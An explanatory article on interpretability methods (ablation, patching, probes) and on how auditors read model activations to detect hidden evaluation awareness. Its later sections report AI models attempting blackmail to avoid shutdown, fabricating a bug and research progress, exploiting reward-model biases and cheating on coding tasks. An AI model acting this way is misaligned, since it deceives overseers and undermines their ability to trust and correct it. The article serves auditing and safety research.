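In a separate test with somewhat larger ablations, Gupta and colleagues held the compensating heads at their original outputs, which prevented them from adjusting.

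| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Fall in the logit difference | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Fall with backup heads held fixed | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Fall with backup and copy-suppression heads held fixed | 0.73 | 1.02 |

In the small model, holding both groups fixed recovers nearly all of the missing effect, mostly through the copy-suppression heads. The large model also has helpful backups, but its copy-suppression heads normally subtract only about 0.2 logits, compared with 1.1 in the small model, so there is less suppression for an ablation to remove. These results come from one kind of sentence, but they give reason not to assume that an ablation understates importance by the same amount in every model. Training can also change the amount. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that the self-repair of one GPT-2 head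 grew as the model was fine-tuned on this task.

The copy-suppression result fits a broader argument in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, that the compensating parts do not switch on in response to damage. The paper models the contribution of a later direction $r$ to the answer as a straight line in the dose given to the core neurons,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

If $\mathrm{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1.5$, the direction lowers the right answer's score by 1 in the unmodified model, where $\lambda = 1$. When an ablation brings the dose to 0, the direction raises the score by 0.5. The direction seems to compensate for the ablation, but $\gamma_r$ is −1.5 in both cases.

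Of 81 later directions in four language models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, though other smooth curves might fit as well. The response also levels off once the dose passes −1. The experiments cover only true-or-false questions, and the directions were chosen because their outputs correspond to words such as "true" and "wrong".

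The paper found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation it checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The difference may come from the interventions, because deleting a head's contribution usually shortens the residual stream, while replacing a neuron's value with its partner's doesn't necessarily do so.

### Credit depends on the direction of the patch

Activation patching avoids artificial values such as zero, but a researcher still has to choose which run to patch. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two directions measure different quantities. Let $Y(a)$ be the output on the clean prompt and $Y(a')$ the output on the corrupted one, and let $M(a)$ and $M(a')$ be a head's values in those runs. Putting the corrupted value into the clean run measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), and putting the clean value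 into the corrupted run measures the pure indirect effect (PIE):

$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \mathrm{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a').$$

The gap between them is an interaction,

$$\mathrm{INT} = \mathrm{NIE} - \mathrm{PIE},$$

which measures how far the head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Two tiny networks show its sign. In both, the units A and B are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the researcher patches A.

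| Output | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, A + B)$, where either unit is enough | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| $A \times B$, where both are needed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Most studies patch corrupted values into a clean run, which misses units that other units can replace. Patching clean values into a corrupted run misses units that have an effect only together with others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found both errors in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. The head with the highest PIE of all 144, at 2.575, has an interaction of −2.281, so its NIE is 0.294, which ranks twelfth. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name are all in the top 26 by NIE, but only one of them is in the top 26 by PIE, because the corrupted prompt contains three different names and leaves them nothing to detect.

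An NIE of 0.294 still correctly measures what the clean run loses when only that head is corrupted, but it is not the head's share of the credit.

The size of the interaction depends on the prompts. If $\delta_M$ is the change in the head's output between the two prompts and $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the head, then, provided the output varies smoothly,

$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B,$$

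where $\bar H$ is an average of the output's second derivatives. The interaction vanishes if the later layers are linear, and it shrinks when the prompts are nearly identical. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, ranking heads by NIE and by PIE gave almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.996. With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

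Nearly identical prompts can hide the mechanism of interest, so using them does not solve the problem. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, it still contains a repeated name. The outputs of the heads that detect repetition therefore change little, and four of the nine also fall out of the top 26 by NIE.

Adding up single-head scores also fails to predict the effect of corrupting a group of heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the 26 heads in the known circuit for this task, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but when they corrupted all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact, since corrupting them alone lowers it by 1.44. Once the circuit is corrupted, they shift the output towards the wrong name.

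A negative interaction does not identify the substitute either. That requires an experiment on the backup heads and the main name-copying heads together. Four backup heads have a negative interaction, but three of them had about the same effect whether or not the main name-copying heads were working. Another backup head had an interaction near zero, but its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main name-copying heads were corrupted.

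### Patches that open an unused route

Researchers often want to patch a single direction within an activation instead of a whole head or layer, and they can search for the direction that changes the output most. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show that such a search can find a direction that changes the output even in a component that the model isn't using for the task.

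Suppose a network copies its input $x$, which is 1 or −1, through three hidden units. Their values are $(x, x, 0)$, and the output is the first unit plus twice the third. The second unit varies with the input, but nothing reads it. The third affects the output, but it is always zero. Now patch the direction that combines the second and third units equally, from a run with $x = -1$ into a run with $x = 1$. The two runs differ by 2 in the second unit, and the patch spreads this change over both:

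$$(1, 1, 0) \;\to\; (1, 0, -1).$$

The output changes from 1 to $1 - 2 = -1$, as if the patch had replaced the input. But the first unit, which alone determines the output in normal use, has not changed. Instead, the patch has activated a dormant unit by using variation in a disconnected one.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They looked for a direction that encodes the order of the names "Mary" and "John", first in an MLP layer that hardly matters for this and then in the residual stream. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

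| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, minus the disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction no longer looks important once the part of it that cannot affect the output is removed, or once the whole layer is patched. The residual stream direction passes both checks. The researchers also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, so finding one is little evidence of what the layer has learned. In GPT-2 XL, they found directions that changed which city the model named for a landmark, in layers where patching the whole activation had almost no effect.

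Makelov and colleagues advise searching for directions to patch in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, which information cannot bypass, and checking how a patch works as well as whether it changes the output. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way the directions were trained and evaluated. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the published version of the original paper. Whether or not the effect should be called an illusion, the 46.7% patch is poor evidence that GPT-2 normally uses that MLP layer to keep track of the order of names.

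### Readable information and used information

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not be using it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with patching in a vision transformer trained to count black squares and rectangles. The model splits an image into patches, each with its own token, and makes its prediction from one extra summary token.

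In the middle layers, probes recovered the total count poorly from the tokens of individual objects. Yet when Huang and Chang replaced an object's token in a one-object image with the same object's token from a two-object image, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2. In the last layers, probes read the count from object tokens more than 90% of the time, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes could also read the count from the summary token by the middle layers, although patching that token changed the answer only near the end.

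Some of this follows from the wiring, because after the last layer an object token has no path to a prediction made from the summary token, however much information the object token contains. The weak probe results in the middle layers are more surprising, although a different kind of probe might have recovered more information. Huang and Chang found the same pattern across 20 pairs of images in one model.

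A component may not carry what its label suggests, even if probes can read information from it and the model needs it for the task. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied one attention head in Qwen2.5-7B that helps with sums about clock times. Ablating a group of five heads led by this one damaged the answers, and probes could read task information from the selected heads. Restoring the head's original output while the model processed the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it.

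Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. In a control where the activation came from another subtraction prompt, it rose by 1.338. The patch had moved some general context, but without the control, the first result would have looked like a switch of operation. None of the attention heads that Quirke tested this way, in three models, transferred a computation cleanly. The method had worked in some easier settings, but Quirke had no positive control for this one, so the tests could have missed a computation that does transfer.

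### From tested prompts to general claims

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy to sort interpretability claims by the evidence they need. A probe that predicts when a model will refuse a request supports a claim about association. An intervention that changes how often the model refuses supports a claim about the average effect of that edit on the tested prompts. The intervention doesn't show that the edited activation is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work on new attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

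An average can also hide what happens on individual prompts. Suppose an edit raises refusals from 20 to 60 out of 100 prompts. This could mean that 40 prompts switched to refusal and none switched back. It could also mean that 60 switched to refusal and the model now answers all 20 prompts it previously refused.

Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims, about what the model would have done on the same prompt under an intervention nobody made, are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. If the claim is about an exact edit to a transformer's activations, a researcher can settle it for that prompt by rerunning the prompt with that edit, and their own refusal example allows this. But most interesting counterfactuals are about a concept, not an exact edit. To test whether the model would have refused if it had recognised a request as harmful, a researcher has to know which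 change to the activations amounts to recognising harm. Several edits could produce a refusal, and the output alone can't show which, if any, is the right one.

### A procedure for a defensible intervention

1. Write down the claim first, including the component, the output, the set of prompts and the replacement value. Use a value from a matched prompt where possible, and repeat the test with another kind of replacement.
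2. Test the code. Ablating a head should change only that head's slice before the heads are mixed, and patching a run with its own values should change nothing.
3. Measure a log-probability or logit difference, and look at individual prompts as well as the average.
4. Select components on one set of prompts and measure them on another. Compare them with random components from the same layers, and repeat the ablation on an unrelated task that the model can do.
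5. Patch in both directions. If the results disagree, or an ablation has surprisingly little effect, ablate suspected substitutes together or hold later components at their original values.
6. If a search produced the direction, remove the part that later weights ignore, and patch the whole activation for comparison.
7. Before claiming that a component carries a particular computation, move its activation to a new prompt, and include a control whose source prompt asks for the same computation as the target.
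8. State the result as an effect of this edit on these prompts, and test new kinds of prompt before extending it.

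## What auditors can conclude from each kind of evidence

A model that behaves well in a test may have recognised the test without mentioning it, so an auditor can't tell from its written answers whether it would behave as well elsewhere. Researchers at Anthropic have looked for this unspoken recognition with the J-lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words. In some audits they followed the J-lens reading with an intervention, and in others they relied on the reading alone.

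### The blackmail test

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the role of an email assistant at an invented company. The emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "threat", "survival" and "shutdown" at the announcement of the shutdown. Early in the prompt it also showed "fake" and "fictional".

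These words suggested that the model recognised the scenario as artificial and might behave well partly for that reason. To test whether this recognition affected its behaviour, the researchers ablated the J-lens directions for 28 tokens, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", at every position in the middle layers. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each, with and without the ablation.

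| | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model stated that it was in a test | 71% | 3% |
| Runs in which it attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

If the ablation made no difference and the runs were independent, all 13 blackmail attempts would fall in the ablated half of the runs about once in 10,000 times. The ablation therefore increased blackmail on these prompts. But the model attempted no blackmail in the other 167 ablated runs, and often reasoned that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation, so recognising the test was only one cause of its good behaviour.

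It is less clear how the ablation worked. An outside reviewer invited by Anthropic pointed out that removing these directions also makes the model less likely to write words such as "test". The absence of those words may change the rest of its written reasoning. In about 52 of the unedited runs, the model didn't mention a test, and none of those runs led to blackmail. If leaving out the words were enough to produce the ablated runs' 7% blackmail rate, we would expect about four cases. The missing words therefore probably don't explain the whole effect, although those 52 runs may have come mostly from versions of the prompt that rarely lead to blackmail.

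The researchers also chose the 28 tokens from readings of the same six prompts and compared the ablated runs with unedited ones. Ablating an equal number of unrelated J-lens directions would show whether some of the blackmail came from general disruption.

Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues has a stronger comparison. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when someone interrupted it. Even without interruptions, the average dishonesty of its progress reports then fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ablating 176 J-lens directions for words such as "ethical" raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25, so the ablation doesn't make every model less honest. The result was less clear on a second benchmark, where a similar ablation raised both models' deception scores, from 0.05 to 0.23 for the trained model and from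 0.38 to 0.48 for the untrained one.

### Audits that rest on a reading alone

In another audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research, and the auditor returned false results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and made up research progress to report instead. In the text of the false results, the J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model left the results out because it recognised a prompt injection.

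The reading is good evidence of the recognition, which would be hard to guess from the model's reply. The claim about why the model omitted the results is causal, and the paper reports no intervention to support it. An auditor could test that claim by ablating those directions and checking whether the model then mentions the results.

Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to find a bug in some code. It failed and inserted one of its own to present as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" as it decided to add the bug. The transcript alone is enough to show that the model fabricated the bug. The J-lens reading adds evidence that the model represented the bug as fake at the time, which makes an honest mistake less likely.

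A suspicious word can also have an innocent source. In a third case, the model replaced a tool's wrong answer with the right one without saying so, but "hiding" had appeared before the tool returned anything. The researchers trace the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

Matched cases help establish what a reading represents. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses 16 pairs of customer records. In each pair, one customer is entitled to a benefit and the other is not. The paper instructs the model to deceive in both cases and compares how strongly the J-lens favours "yes" over "no". Because the instruction is the same, any difference in the reading must come from the records. This control can show that the model represents the truth while lying, but not that the representation affects its answer.

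### Tests with known answers

Researchers can check a tool on a model organism, a model they have trained to have a known flaw. Gurnee and colleagues tried the J-lens on two.

The first model had learned to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 J-lens words even on unrelated prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never did in a version without the hidden aim. The researchers knew which words to count, but an auditor who didn't would have to pick them out from ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

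The second model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared often for this model and almost never for a clean one. But they were already common in an earlier version that had read documents about cheating and had not yet learned to cheat in training. The words therefore don't distinguish a model that cheats from one that has only read about cheating.

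Evaluation awareness is harder to test, because a model may recognise one prompt as a test and not another. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to mark when it recognises an evaluation, by fine-tuning it on documents about an invented family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most mentions of evaluations and the symbol from its reasoning. When the system prompt stated that the model was not being evaluated, it used the symbol in less than 1% of answers on every benchmark, so the idea of an evaluation does affect its use of the symbol.

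They then used the J-lens to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model began to reason. They evaluated the predictions by AUC, the chance that a prompt with the symbol scores higher than one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. For example, if two prompts with the symbol score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.6 and 0.2, the prompt with the symbol scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

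| Benchmark | Original word list | Extended word list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (users' conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The original list was little better than guessing on three of the four benchmarks. The extended list, which compares words about evaluation with words about deployment, did better, but Donnelly and colleagues conclude that neither it nor the other tools they tried were reliable. The best linear probe had a median of 0.661.

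Even 0.717 is probably inflated, because the extended list was the best of 22 ways of scoring the J-lens, and because every BBH prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make". That first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians are 0.519 and 0.657.

However, the benchmark provides little evidence about cases like the blackmail test, because the model uses the symbol mostly with exam-like formats. On Agentic Misalignment, a set of workplace scenarios related to that test, the model used the symbol in only 0.4% of runs, even when the prompt stated that it was in an evaluation. The researchers also fitted the J-lens on the original model and applied it to the fine-tuned one, which may have made the lens less accurate.

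### When the expected words do not appear

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to treat any statement inside a special tag in its prompt as true. They couldn't tell from its behaviour whether it believed the statements or had only learned to act as if it did, especially since one stage of training rewarded it for never mentioning the tag. So they counted how often words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared in the J-lens as the model answered. In the trained model, these words were about as rare when the tagged statement was false as when it was true.

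That result is informative because the J-lens does show such words in other cases. They appeared far more often when the original model read false statements in the tag, and they also appeared when a model trained to believe one false fact read a different one. The trained model itself showed more of them when the same statements appeared outside the tag, so training had not simply made them undetectable.

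Sutradhar and Roger say only that the result "suggests" the model doesn't treat the statement as false. Another of their tests supports this caution. When a user pushed back, the model gave up the false statement more readily than models trained on documents about that one fact, although their J-lens readings were similar. Auditors therefore can't conclude from similar readings that two models hold a belief equally firmly.

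Failing to find a concept is weaker evidence without such controls. Gurnee and colleagues gave an automated auditor the J-lens and a conversation in which a user wrote in English, mentioned vodka and received a reply in Russian. They asked the auditor whether the model had represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka". The auditor found no Russian-specific words in the one layer it could read, and answered no. The benchmark's answer was yes, based on a natural-language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. That tool may be wrong, but the J-lens can also miss a concept that has no single-word name or that appears in a layer the auditor couldn't read.

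Auditors also have reason to expect no J-space evidence in some of the cases that worry them most. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't claim that all strategic or misaligned reasoning passes through the J-space. Sufficiently practised misbehaviour might bypass it, much as the model could still continue a passage in fluent Spanish after they had swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space.

### Four claims that need different evidence

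A component matters if changing it alters the behaviour more than comparable changes elsewhere do. It is needed if the behaviour fails without it, and it suffices if adding it where it was missing produces the behaviour. In the earlier two-unit examples, either unit suffices for $\min(1, A + B)$, while $A \times B$ needs both. A claim that nothing relevant is present also covers every component that the auditor did not test.

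| Claim about the blackmail test | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Recognising the test matters | Attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 after ablation, though the comparison was with unedited runs |
| Good behaviour needs that recognition | Contradicted by 167 of the 180 ablated runs |
| That recognition suffices for good behaviour | Would require adding it to runs that otherwise end in blackmail |
| The model has no tendency to blackmail | Contradicted by the ablated runs, although the unedited runs showed none |

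A clean record, as in the last row, establishes little. Even for the same prompts and the unedited model, a result of 0 in 180 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7% at the 95% confidence level.

### Cheap readings as a screen

The invited reviewer considered the J-lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. The case of the false search results impressed the reviewer, who would not have thought of a prompt injection on first reading the transcript. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

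The main argument for using the J-lens anyway is that it takes less compute. *Silent Alarm* (2026) explains that a behavioural test has to generate a response token by token and then pass it to a second model for grading. A J-lens reading of a prompt needs no generated text, so an auditor can take readings of many prompts and run behavioural tests only on the suspicious ones.

An auditor who uses the J-lens to look for unspoken evaluation awareness should expect many false alarms. Gurnee and colleagues scored activations from Opus 4.6 by how strongly the J-lens favoured "fictional" and "simulation" over unrelated words. They compared the scores with the output of the natural-language autoencoder, which flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions for unspoken evaluation awareness. The scores separated flagged from unflagged positions with an AUC of 0.853. If the scores of the two groups follow bell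 curves with the same spread, a threshold that catches 70% of the flagged positions also catches about 17% of the others, giving about 139 correct alerts and 15,800 false ones.

More than 99% of those alerts would be wrong if the auditor treated them as findings. If the auditor instead uses the same threshold to choose what to examine next, they can skip five-sixths of the positions and still catch 70% of the relevant ones. They should also examine a random sample of the skipped positions to estimate what the threshold missed.

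### An invented audit

Suppose a lender uses an open-weight language model to recommend whether to approve loans. An auditor wants to know whether the applicant's name affects the recommendation, and by what route. The numbers in this example are invented.

The auditor takes 400 applications and makes a copy of each that differs only in the name, so that one version has a foreign-sounding name and the other does not. On the first 200 pairs, the foreign-sounding name lowers the logit of "approve" relative to "decline" by an average of 0.40. Changing the name is an intervention on the input, so this difference shows that the name affects the model's output. To correct the effect, the lender still needs to know how it arises.

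Readings from the same 200 pairs suggest two routes, which the auditor ranks before changing any activations:

1. The model represents the applicant as foreign, and this lowers the approval score. "Foreign" or "immigrant" appears among the top 25 J-lens words in 62% of the foreign-sounding versions and 3% of their twins. Attribution patching estimates an effect of −0.30 for these directions.
2. A head in layer 17 carries the name to the final position. It puts 60% of its attention on the name, but attribution patching estimates an effect of only −0.05.

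The auditor tests both routes on the other 200 pairs, where the gap is again 0.40. Each test replaces part of the foreign-sounding version's activation with the corresponding part of its twin's activation.

| What the auditor replaces | Logits recovered, out of 0.40 |
|---|---|
| Directions for "foreign" and related words | 0.25 |
| Unrelated directions, with changes of the same size | 0.02 |
| The head in layer 17 | 0.01 |
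| That head and its suspected backups together | 0.02 |
| Twenty low-ranked heads, chosen at random | 0.03 |

The head that the auditor identified from the attention pattern had almost no effect, even after allowing for self-repair. The directions identified with the J-lens carried much of the name's influence. Patching them in reverse, from the foreign-sounding version into the twin, lowered the twin's score by 0.22, so these directions are enough to produce about half of the gap. The foreign-sounding name changed 14 of the 200 recommendations from approval to refusal, and 5 of those 14 remained refusals after the auditor replaced the "foreign" directions.

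The conclusion could read:

> On 200 pairs of applications not used to choose the components, a foreign-sounding name lowered the model's approval score by 0.40 logits and turned 14 approvals into refusals. Replacing the directions associated with "foreign" removed about 60% of this gap, while equal changes to unrelated directions removed 5%. These directions therefore carry part of the name's influence, but the audit did not identify what carries the rest. The results apply to this version of the model and to similar applications.

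The auditor could not claim that removing these directions makes the model fair, because five refusals and 0.15 logits remain. The audit also does not rule out that the model infers the applicant's background from other information, such as an address.

### What outside evaluators can examine

The auditor in this example had the model's weights. Donnelly and colleagues likewise had the weights of the Qwen models, as did Sutradhar and Roger. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models depend on the access those companies give them.

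METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported that OpenAI gave it API access to two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol for testing in June 2026, along with the model's raw chain of thought (its unedited written reasoning), a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. Its list includes no weights or activations. An evaluator with this access can change prompts and read the reasoning, but can't compute a Jacobian or ablate a head.

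Evaluators gained more access that autumn. Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months under agreed limits (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Another, Transluce, is spending six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's arrangements fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

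Outside evaluators with access to a company's staff and documents may not have permission to record or edit activations, and it is unclear whether they can do either at these two companies. They may also be unable to publish what they find. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the pace of research rather than a model's internals, METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

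An evaluator who can't edit activations could still ask the company to run an ablation. The evaluator would need to choose the directions, prompts and controls in advance, and ask for the results of every run.
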